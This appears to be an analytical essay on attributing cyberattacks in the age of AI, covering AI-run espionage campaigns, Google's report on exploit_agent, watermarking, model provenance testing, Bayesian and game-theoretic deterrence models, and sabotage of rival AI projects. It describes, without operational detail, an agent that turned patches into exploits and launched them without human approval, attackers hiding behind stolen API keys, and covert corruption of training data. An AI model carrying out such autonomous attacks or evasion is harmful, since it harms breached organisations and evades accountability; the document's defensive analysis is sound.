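Skill has lost more of its value as evidence for attribution. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that investigators had associated sophistication with states for decades. Anthropic now considers it an unreliable sign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had described an AI-run campaign by a suspected state group, GTG-1002. By September 2026, the company had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated. The French-speaking activist,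 apparently working alone, gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) similarly questions whether technical sophistication is a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of state groups and 2% of criminal groups could run a certain kind of campaign. Seeing such a campaign multiplies the odds that a state was responsible by 60/2, or 30. If AI raises the criminals' share to 40%, the same observation multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so it hardly helps investigators distinguish between the suspects.

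Anthropic may be overstating the change when it says that intent has replaced sophistication as the main difference between states and criminals. It chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, argues in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations. States also have resources beyond coding skill, and a language model would not have given a small criminal group the inside knowledge or the test centrifuges behind Stuxnet.

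### Google's exploit_agent report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a system that the group's researchers named exploit_agent. They found it on a staging server (a machine on which attackers prepare their tools) that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The previous edition, published two months earlier, had reported no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets.

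The system, exploit_agent, took advantage of the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. The changed lines are clues to the flaw the developer fixed. exploit_agent used several language models, some run locally, to infer the flaw, write an exploit and launch it against sites without waiting for a person's approval.

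Otto reports that Google believes this was the first cyberattack run from end to end by AI, with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee gave Information Age a narrower description, in which AI found the flaw, wrote the exploit and used it to gain access. The server also held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells, including one that deleted rival attackers' shells. The published descriptions do not establish that agents ran these later steps alone. Somebody also had to install the system and supply the keys for its models. Matthews (2026) adds in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached.

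The server held data stolen from victims, and its records suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education sites. The attribution rests on Russian-language comments, including an instruction in a configuration file to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". The researchers concluded that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it or both, but they named no group or state.

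That restraint seems right, because many people outside Russia speak Russian, and one person may have written software that another ran. The comment's wording would also suit a note from an AI coding assistant to its user, in which case it would indicate little beyond the language of their conversation. Google's success also depended on the exposed server. Investigators with only the victims' logs might have recognised an automated attack without seeing any Russian.

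### The dispute over whether AI makes attribution harder

The most pessimistic view is that AI will make confident attribution impossible. If any group can use AI to write any code, in any language, at any hour and with great skill, none of these features can identify a culprit. The argument is strongest when investigators have only the traces on a victim's network and the attacker was careful enough to leave no others.

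Lee argues more narrowly that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the models' developers do not report criminal misuse as Anthropic and OpenAI do. To show how AI could change who can see an attacker, he cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company that observed Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attack volume after they handed reconnaissance and malware development to the Chinese model DeepSeek and other open-source models. Lee considers this more consequential than a July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated the tool, could not determine which model it used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source.

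Other researchers have found that agents leave plenty of evidence. According to Riley, Google's researchers think that unrestricted agents are easier to detect for now because they leave a noisy forensic trail. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Such evidence helps defenders more with detection than with attribution. A burst of rapid, repetitive commands may show that an agent was at work without showing whose it was. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, makes the assumption in the title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, evidence that an attacker used AI does not rule out any suspect.

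The better reason for optimism is that agents keep their own records. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from May 2026 in which an agent running on DeepSeek identified a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and tried to exploit it. The record preserved the operator's initial task and the steps that followed, whereas in an ordinary intrusion investigators have to infer the plan from its effects. But the researchers could not recover any later input from the operator, which might mean there was none or that the record was incomplete.

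The evidence so far does not support the claim that attribution will become impossible. Anthropic warned that attackers' skill had become unreliable as evidence for attribution, but in the same report it traced operations to a French company and to students in Hunan. Both groups used Anthropic's service, however, so these cases are weak evidence about attackers who run a model themselves. AI's overall effect on attribution is still unclear and will depend heavily on whether investigators can obtain records from the people who run the models.

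### What model providers can see

A company that offers a model over the internet can keep account details, payment information, IP addresses, and users' requests and the model's answers. These records may show an attacker planning an operation before any victim notices it. They can also reveal intent, the evidence that technical traces most often lack and that analysts using the Q Model would otherwise seek from intelligence sources.

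The provider's view has gaps too. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the content leaves its platform, and then relies on public reporting and data from other companies. Its investigation of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which also independently confirmed who was involved. The provider's records and the outside research together were stronger evidence than either alone. Outsiders still cannot inspect the records, so they have to trust Anthropic's reading of them, just as they have to trust a security company's account of its customers' networks.

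Stolen access is a bigger problem. An API key is a code that lets a program use a company's model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic points out that a thief gains "cover" as well as free computing, because the activity appears under the owner's name. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing their own traffic with the owners'. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

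This is close to the multi-stage attack that Clark and Landau described in 2011, with a stolen account in place of a compromised computer. Resellers add another stage. Anthropic found traders who offered cheap access to Claude and secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Otto also reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. When a company forwards requests to Claude, Anthropic's account records would identify that company, but only the company's records could identify the customer.

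### Agent identifiers and watermarks

Agent identifiers are meant to link an agent explicitly to its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to tie an agent's actions to the agent itself, its user or another responsible party. An agent could carry an ID that a website can check, and a separate process could bind that ID to the legal identity of a person or company. If the agent then caused damage, the site would have a record of whom to ask.

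The proposal suits agents that do legitimate business, since a shop or bank could refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier. It helps less against intruders, for the reason Clark and Landau gave against putting licence plates on internet traffic. An attacker can use somebody else's credentials, and an agent that breaks in through a software flaw never has to present any. Linking IDs to users would also create a record of what people do through their agents, which a government could abuse.

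A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to its output. Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues set out an influential method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the system uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

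If a text has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If the green list contains half the vocabulary, an ordinary 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens. A count of 130 gives a z-score of about 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. Results are weaker for short texts and for code, where the next token is often nearly fixed and the system has little room to favour green ones. Rewriting the text also weakens the pattern. A match identifies the watermarking system but not the user, so investigators still need account records.

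Software that the operator controls adds this kind of watermark while the model generates text. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, users can leave this step out.

### Testing which model came from which

Provenance tests look for similarities that remain after someone modifies a model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another, for example through further training. The tester only needs to be able to prompt both models, and counts how often they produce the same next token.

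Unrelated models also agree fairly often because much of language is predictable. The tester therefore measures how often the suspected descendant agrees with unrelated control models. The tester reports a derivation only if agreement with the alleged parent is significantly higher than this baseline, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test had a precision of 90–95% (5–10% of the derivations it reported were false) and a recall of 80–90% (it missed 10–20% of the real ones). These error rates would be acceptable for deciding which models to examine further, but they are too high for a serious accusation based on the test alone. Precision also falls when fewer of the tested pairs are related, so an investigator who checks one suspect model against hundreds of unlikely parents should expect a larger share of false alarms.

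The models in the study were much smaller than the leading models, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). A more basic limit is that the test requires access to the suspect model. Investigators of an intrusion often have only some code and a list of commands, as Dream's failure to identify the model in the Taiwan case suggests. If they seized the attacker's server and found a modified open-weight model on it, a provenance test might identify the original developer but not the attacker, since anyone could have downloaded the same model.

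## How sure a state must be before it acts

Forensic evidence usually leaves some doubt about who carried out an intrusion, so a government has to decide whether it is sure enough to accuse, sanction or attack a suspect. Rid and Buchanan left open how much evidence should be enough. The answer depends on the quality of the evidence, the harm each possible mistake would do, and how suspects might change their behaviour once they know how the government decides.

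### Weighing one piece of evidence

Suppose a government suspects three states, A, B and C, of an intrusion. Based on the states' motives and past behaviour, its analysts give A a 60% chance of being responsible, B 30% and C 10%. They then find a hacking tool that they have previously linked to A. They estimate that half of A's operations would leave this tool behind, compared with 5% of B's or C's.

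Bayes' rule combines the starting probabilities with the new evidence. The analysts multiply each suspect's starting probability by the chance that this suspect's operation would leave the tool, then divide by the total for all three:

P(A given the tool) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.32 ≈ 94%.

Now suppose B has a copy of the tool and would plant it in 40% of its operations to incriminate A. The total rises to 0.425, and the probability that A is responsible falls to about 71%.

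| Suspect | Before finding the tool | After, if B rarely has the tool | After, if B often plants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 94% | 71% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 28% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The analysts found the same tool in both cases. The results differ only because of an assumption about how often B plants evidence, which is hard to estimate because B tries to hide it. The list of suspects is an assumption too. If a fourth state was responsible, the calculation would still divide all the probability among A, B and C.

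### The threshold for action

A government can punish an innocent state or spare a guilty one. Let I be the cost of punishing an innocent state, S the cost of sparing a guilty one, and p the probability that the suspect is guilty. Punishing the suspect carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × I, and sparing it carries an expected cost of p × S. Punishment is the better choice when

p > I / (I + S).

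If punishing an innocent state is four times as bad as sparing a guilty one, the threshold for acting is 4/5, or 80%. The government should act against A if it is 94% sure that A is responsible, but not if it is 71% sure. B would need to plant the tool in only about 23% of its operations to lower the government's confidence in A's guilt to 80%. A false flag can therefore protect the real culprit even if nobody fully believes it, because doubt may be enough to prevent a response.

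The threshold depends on the response. A government that can easily withdraw a diplomatic protest might consider protesting to an innocent state as harmful as sparing a guilty one, which gives a threshold of 50%. For a missile strike, the ratio of these harms might be 19 to 1 and the threshold 95%, so the 94% case would fall short. But if the strike would also prevent a second attack, sparing the guilty state becomes more harmful, and a ratio of 19 to 4 would lower the threshold to about 83%. A severe attack does not automatically justify acting on weaker evidence, because it may increase the harm from both mistakes. A government can choose a milder response when it is less sure, though courts have their own legal standards of proof.

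### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, attackers used data-wiping malware, later named Olympic Destroyer, against the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* reports that within a few days research teams had found features associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea.

The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky researchers compared the malware with samples from Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus, and reported on the company's Securelist site that both programs erased files by overwriting them with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes. They considered this a weak link, but then found that the two programs had identical Rich headers, blocks of data in which Microsoft's development tools record what they used to build a program.

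An exact match is weaker evidence if someone could have faked it. This header did not fit the program that contained it, and the researchers concluded on Securelist that someone had deliberately copied it from a Bluenoroff sample. The match therefore suggested that somebody wanted to frame Lazarus, rather than that Lazarus was responsible.

Exposing a false flag does not identify the forger. In the example with three suspects, suppose the analysts prove that someone planted the tool. A would rarely frame itself, so assume the chance of this finding is 2% if A was responsible and 40% if B or C was. A's probability falls to about 7%, B's rises to 70% and C's to 23%. B is now the main suspect only because it started ahead of C, and its 70% is still below the government's 80% threshold.

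Researchers had a similar difficulty with Olympic Destroyer. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that the conflicting code similarities might be an attempt to "dilute evidence and confuse researchers". Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that both accept Bitcoin, and that Kaspersky had seen these and some other habits in Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. SecurityWeek raised the possibility that Russian hackers had framed Lazarus in return for an earlier North Korean attempt to frame Russians. Such theories are hard to test because almost any clue can be made to fit by assuming another layer of deception.

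American authorities blamed the Olympic Destroyer cyberattack on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the GRU had also used North Korean internet addresses, and that North Korea was already under suspicion because of its hack of Sony Pictures. The case shows that forensic work can expose a planted clue, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

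### High-value targets

The starting probabilities and the quality of the evidence depend partly on what states choose to do. *Tipping the scales* (Lindsay, 2015) argues that governments are better able to attribute and deter attacks on their most valuable targets, because they will spend more on investigating a major attack and accept greater losses to punish it. Ambitious attackers also have to keep up their deception through longer, more complicated operations, which gives them more chances to expose themselves. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) summarises the policy conclusion as deterrence for high-value targets, and denial and defence for lower-value ones.

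If Lindsay is right, constant minor intrusions do not show that deterrence would fail against a serious attack. The argument depends on two assumptions, that more damaging attacks are harder to carry out and that attackers expect the victim to investigate them thoroughly. AI agents could weaken the first assumption by doing the long preparation that used to expose intruders.

High stakes can also make a government act too early. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered intruders taking sensitive data from military networks. The traffic came from Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, eventually traced the intrusions to three teenagers in San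 Francisco and Israel. A government under pressure might act before its investigators have identified the culprits.

### Blame as a game

A government that knows who attacked it may still stay silent. Edwards and colleagues explain this with a game in which an attacker decides whether to attack and the victim then decides whether to assign blame. Blame hurts an attacker only if the attacker is *vulnerable*, perhaps because the victim can hit back or because exposure would be damaging. A *knowledgeable* victim knows whether blame would work, while other victims must estimate this.

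A victim without this knowledge gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker and loses C by blaming an invulnerable one. Silence costs it n, for instance through public anger at the lack of a response. If v is its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, blame pays when

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

With C at 4, g at 1 and no cost of silence, the threshold is again 80%. If public anger raises the cost of silence, n, to 1, the threshold drops to 60% with no new evidence. Unlike the earlier threshold, this one applies to v, the chance that blame will hurt the attacker, which can be low even when the attacker's identity is certain.

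Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good response, so accusing Israel would only have made it look weak. In 2016, by contrast, growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would work.

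An invulnerable attacker in this game always attacks. If the victim is confident enough to blame a vulnerable attacker, that attacker attacks only if its gain, G, exceeds its loss from blame, l. If the victim lacks that confidence, the attacker holds back only when it believes the chance of facing a knowledgeable victim is greater than G/l. Even a modest risk of exposure can therefore deter an attacker with much more to lose than to gain. For example, an attacker that stands to gain 2 and lose 10 would hold back if it put the chance of facing a knowledgeable victim above 20%.

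Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. In their model, this holds when the attacker is invulnerable, because better evidence does not give the victim a way to punish it. Better attribution can help against a vulnerable attacker with more to lose than to gain, which leaves a knowledgeable victim alone but may attack one that cannot attribute the attack. Edwards and colleagues also find that peace could be more stable if both states improved their attribution, because a state that expects to be an easy victim might strike first.

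These results assume a single round between two players, with vulnerability fixed in advance and a victim that never knowingly blames an innocent state. A third party or an accident can start a conflict if the victim blames the wrong state and that state attacks in response, but the third party makes no choices in the model. Edwards and colleagues admit that policymakers would struggle to estimate the costs and beliefs, so the Syrian and American cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

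### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues model several potential attackers and one defender, which is closer to the problem of choosing among A, B and C. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all the available evidence, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal may suggest that nothing happened, and it can mislead in three ways:

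- In a *detection failure*, the defender misses a real attack. For more than a year, Iran blamed the centrifuge failures that Stuxnet caused on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
- In a *false alarm*, the defender sees an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which was really a test by hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.
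- In a *misidentification*, the defender blames the wrong attacker, as the United States did in Solar Sunrise.

Retaliating against a guilty suspect is worth y to the defender, and retaliating against an innocent one is worth y − 1. The defender therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, because the defender loses 0.8 by retaliating against an innocent suspect, four times the 0.2 it forgoes by not retaliating against a guilty one.

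A potential attacker compares its gain from attacking with the extra risk of punishment, measured as a share of the cost of being punished. For each possible signal, it multiplies

(chance of the signal after its attack − chance of the signal with no attack) × chance of retaliation after the signal,

then adds up the results. It attacks if its gain exceeds the total. In equilibrium each attacker is responding as well as it can to the defender, and the defender's suspicions match how often each attacker really attacks. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium.

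The starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% are therefore no longer fixed. If A becomes more aggressive, every attack looks more like A's work, and B and C come under less suspicion, which gives them more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues credit Rid and Buchanan with treating attribution as a matter of probability, but object that the two left out this strategic effect.

The same effect explains which states attackers imitate. In an extension of the model where one attacker can imitate others, that attacker prefers to imitate states that are aggressive and easy to imitate. It also prefers states whose real attacks are easy to detect and identify, since a clue pointing to such a state is more convincing. North Korea's reputation made it a useful state to imitate in 2018.

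In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, provided that the defender correctly identifies who launched the newly detected ones or that better detection leaves the accuracy of identification unchanged. However, a defender can benefit from missing an attack that it would otherwise have detected but failed to attribute. For example, if attacks by teenagers make the United States doubt real evidence against Iraq, the United States may deter Iraq better if it doesn't detect the teenagers' attacks.

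Other improvements can make deterrence worse. In one of the paper's examples, the United States watches for attacks from North Korean servers and retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure. A warning appears after three-quarters of real attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, which makes a warning exactly 50% likely to be real, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of warnings.

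American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. Ordinary warnings, those without the snippet, now follow only half of attacks, while false alarms are as common as before. If North Korea still attacked a quarter of the time, an ordinary warning would be only 40% likely to be genuine, and the United States would ignore it. The United States always retaliates when the snippet appears, but this happens after too few attacks to deter North Korea. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until ordinary warnings are credible again. Its attack rate rises from 25% to about 33%, even though the United States has strictly better information.

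Detecting more attacks can also backfire if their origin is unclear. Baliga and colleagues imagine that Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them, but they look like Saudi attacks. Signs of a Saudi attack are now too unreliable for Iran to act on, so it stops retaliating after them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, the increase makes signs of an Israeli attack less reliable too. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

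These examples prove that better attribution can weaken deterrence, but they do not show how often it does. In the Iranian case, the original evidence gave a 76% probability that Israel was responsible, barely above the threshold, so a small change was enough to stop the retaliation. The results also hold only if attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A defender that keeps an improvement secret can only benefit from it.

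The defender in these examples also decides whether to retaliate after each attack and cannot commit to a policy in advance. If it could, every attacker would attack less. The best policy involves more retaliation after some signals but may involve less after ambiguous ones. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky accordingly advise retaliating aggressively when the information is good and accepting that some attacks will go unanswered. They also argue that concentrating only on China and Russia would encourage other adversaries.

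### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply deterrence to the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might dominate the rest, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They argue that rival states would sabotage the project to prevent either outcome, and that if every state expects this, none has a reason to start such a project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stalemate of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists between the leading AI powers.

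Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage. A rival could then covertly corrupt a model or its training data, openly attack a data centre's power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the site. Developers could bury their data centres to protect them, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long. It would cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

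A rival considering sabotage must first identify a dangerous project and its owner. It may consider leaving a dangerous project alone a worse mistake than disabling a harmless one. If it considers the first mistake nine times as bad, it would act once the probability that a project is dangerous reached 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It would therefore sabotage a project that it considered 90% likely to be harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project unacceptably risky, so the most nervous rival effectively sets the standard for everyone.

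One proposal is for states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they are less likely to misjudge a rival's AI project. AI systems could examine code on site and report only whether a facility complied, which would protect its secrets. Clear results would help a state tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, but if the results were ambiguous, it would still have to decide whether to act without being sure.

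### Telling sabotage from failure

The owner of a failed project has a different attribution problem because it must first establish whether anyone sabotaged the project. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this helps conceal many cyberattacks. A model may disappoint because of poor design, faulty chips or corrupted data, and the data may have been corrupted by accident.

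Suppose, for illustration, that rivals sabotage 5% of large training runs. A sabotaged run disappoints 80% of the time and an ordinary one 20% of the time. The probability that sabotage caused a disappointing run is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

A poor result alone is weak evidence of sabotage. If investigators also find unexplained changes to the training data, which they would expect in half of sabotaged training runs and 2% of other disappointing ones, the probability of sabotage rises to about 84%. They could get this kind of evidence from records of who changed the data, or by repeating part of the run from a saved copy of the model. They would still need to find out which rival was responsible, and that rival might have made the sabotage look like another rival's work.

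Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet. Iran did not realise it was under attack, so it had nobody to retaliate against, but it also had no reason to regard the failures as a warning. An AI developer who mistakes sabotage for bad luck will probably fix the apparent fault and start again. The attack may delay the project, but it does not by itself deter the developer from starting another project.

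### Whether deniability makes sabotage safer

A state that uses the threat of sabotage as a deterrent must make the threat visible, but it has reasons to hide the sabotage itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want each state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. They also recommend developing cyberattacks that leave few obvious signs of intrusion, since these would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". A state can do both by announcing that it will stop dangerous projects without admitting to any particular operation. But the two aims conflict when the victim needs to know who attacked it and why, because a deniable attack leaves both unclear.

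Deniability can help if the victim wants to avoid a conflict. The model by Edwards and colleagues suggests that this is because a government under less public pressure to respond loses less by tolerating an attack. A state that suspects sabotage could blame a technical fault and quietly abandon the project, much as Syria avoided an immediate confrontation with Israel.

Deniability becomes more dangerous when there are several potential saboteurs. If one state is known for sabotaging AI projects, others can attack while it takes the blame, and a third state could provoke a conflict between two rivals. An accident could also provoke conflict, because a government that already expects sabotage may treat a failed training run as proof of it, especially if it believes that losing the AI race would threaten its survival. Deniable sabotage therefore looks safest when it is limited and the victim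 is cautious, which are not the conditions MAIM assumes.

Baliga and colleagues find that having a less destructive weapon can weaken deterrence, because an uncertain defender may use it when it would otherwise have chosen a stronger one. Similarly, a state that can launch many small cyberattacks might keep delaying a rival's project without ever threatening enough damage to stop it. The result applies only partly to MAIM, because Baliga and colleagues model punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage can prevent a project from succeeding. Even a weak attack may therefore be enough if well timed. A covert cyberattack is also far less likely than a missile to kill people or start a war.

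Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such a regime would stay stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. In their view, mutual threats of sabotage work only if states can see and reach each other's projects. They thought both conditions probably held in 2025, when frontier training required many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Developers would also need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate.

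Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. They expect states to supplement spying with inspections, and suggest that AI inspectors could still help if training later needs less computing power. They would place data centres far from cities to limit casualties. They respond to proposals for a voluntary halt by arguing that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. But they regard the standoff as temporary, and Barnett and Scher also want to know how mutual sabotage could give way to a verified agreement. The two sides therefore disagree less about the goal than about whether the standoff is a tolerable way to reach it.

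Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate everyone else, which is the assumption that makes sabotage seem worthwhile. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They warn that states have an incentive to start a preventive war if they believe AGI would bring such dominance, and they prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. If a government came to share their doubt and judged that sparing a dangerous project was only as bad as disabling a harmless one, its threshold for sabotage would rise from 10% to 50%.

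## Public accusations and who is believed

A government that is sure enough who carried out a cyber attack to act on it can accuse the culprit publicly, complain through diplomatic channels or stay silent. If it makes a public accusation, outsiders must decide whether to believe it, usually without seeing the government's best evidence. AI companies face similar choices when they catch intruders using their models or rivals copying those models.

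### Reasons to accuse and reasons for silence

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken tens of millions of sensitive personnel records. Suspicion fell on China, but two years later the United States had still not formally accused it, as Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues noted in *Stateless Attribution* (2017). James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" (Eichensehr, *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, 2019), and added that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

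American officials had been less forgiving in May 2014, when prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis, in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), explain how such choices can help create norms. In their account, an accusation combines attribution with exposure, which makes the conduct known, and condemnation, which marks it as wrong. Condemning conduct proposes a rule that other states can endorse, dispute or ignore, so an accuser may gain something even if the accused feels no shame. By condemning commercial theft but not the theft of government personnel records, the United States distinguished between the two. In September 2015 it agreed with China that neither would conduct or knowingly support hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage, and the other G20 countries later accepted the same rule.

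Public accusations are hard to use consistently. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, discusses American practice in Levite, Lu and colleagues' *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (2022), a joint volume by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. He warns that condemning some operations may imply approval of others. He also notes that the United States accuses states over operations that break no agreed norm, simply because they are hostile. Other governments then cannot easily tell whether the United States is asserting a rule or only expressing displeasure.

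In 2021, Florian Egloff and Max Smeets published a framework for deciding whether to attribute a cyber attack publicly. They group the considerations under intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical context and the action that will follow. Good intelligence can be a reason for silence, since an accusation may show the culprit how the government caught it. A severe attack is hard to ignore, but the government may be negotiating with the culprit about something more important. Once the government names a culprit, the public will expect a response, which the government may be unable or unwilling to give. They conclude that more public attribution is not always better, and advise governments to pursue a consistent goal while weighing the risks case by case.

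A private complaint avoids some of these problems. Lu Chuanying, who directs research on cyberspace governance at the Shanghai institutes, writes that accused states sometimes deny an operation and quietly end it, which is easier if nobody has embarrassed them in public. But a private complaint does not warn other potential victims or show other states how much the accuser can detect. According to Ariel Levite and June Lee's chapter in Levite and colleagues, Western governments often say at first that a state was behind an attack without naming it, even when they are already confident which state it was. This gives them time to choose a response or try quiet diplomacy.

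### Sony Pictures

In November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace hacked Sony Pictures, disrupted its business and released internal emails, personal information and unreleased films. It also threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. On 19 December the FBI announced that the North Korean government was responsible.

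Davis and colleagues list the FBI's three published reasons for attributing the Sony attack to North Korea. The malware that deleted Sony's data had links to malware North Koreans had developed earlier. The attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that used in other North Korean activity, and their tools resembled those used in an attack on South Korean banks. All three reasons relied on similarities between the Sony attack and earlier ones, so they could persuade only people who accepted the earlier attributions and thought it unlikely that somebody had copied the tools. The FBI said it could not release the rest of its evidence without endangering sources and methods.

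Many security specialists were unconvinced. North Korea had an obvious motive, but so might a disgruntled employee, and the security company Norse promoted a theory that a former Sony worker had taken part. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, responded to the sceptics by saying that the attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real internet addresses, and that only North Koreans used those addresses. Later that month the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. That would explain why the government was so confident and so reluctant to show its evidence.

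Security companies and prosecutors later published better evidence. In February 2016 a coalition of companies led by Novetta published Operation Blockbuster, a technical study that connected the Sony attackers to the Lazarus group but did not blame the North Korean state. In September 2018 American prosecutors released a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants to obtain records from roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, so they could publish their findings without exposing the NSA's access.

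The United States imposed sanctions within weeks of the accusation, but the complaint did not appear for nearly four years. Sceptics in December 2014 could not have known that such evidence would emerge. Rid and Buchanan's advice to publish more is therefore hardest to follow early in a case, when a government most needs outsiders to believe it.

### Who should make the accusation

Companies make most public attributions. Grindal and colleagues, of the Internet Governance Project, examined 82 state-sponsored incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Only private organisations, including news media, named a culprit in 48 of them, and only governments did in 15. Both did in seven, and nobody did in the remaining 12. The sample includes only incidents that became public, so it probably exaggerates how often anyone identifies a culprit.

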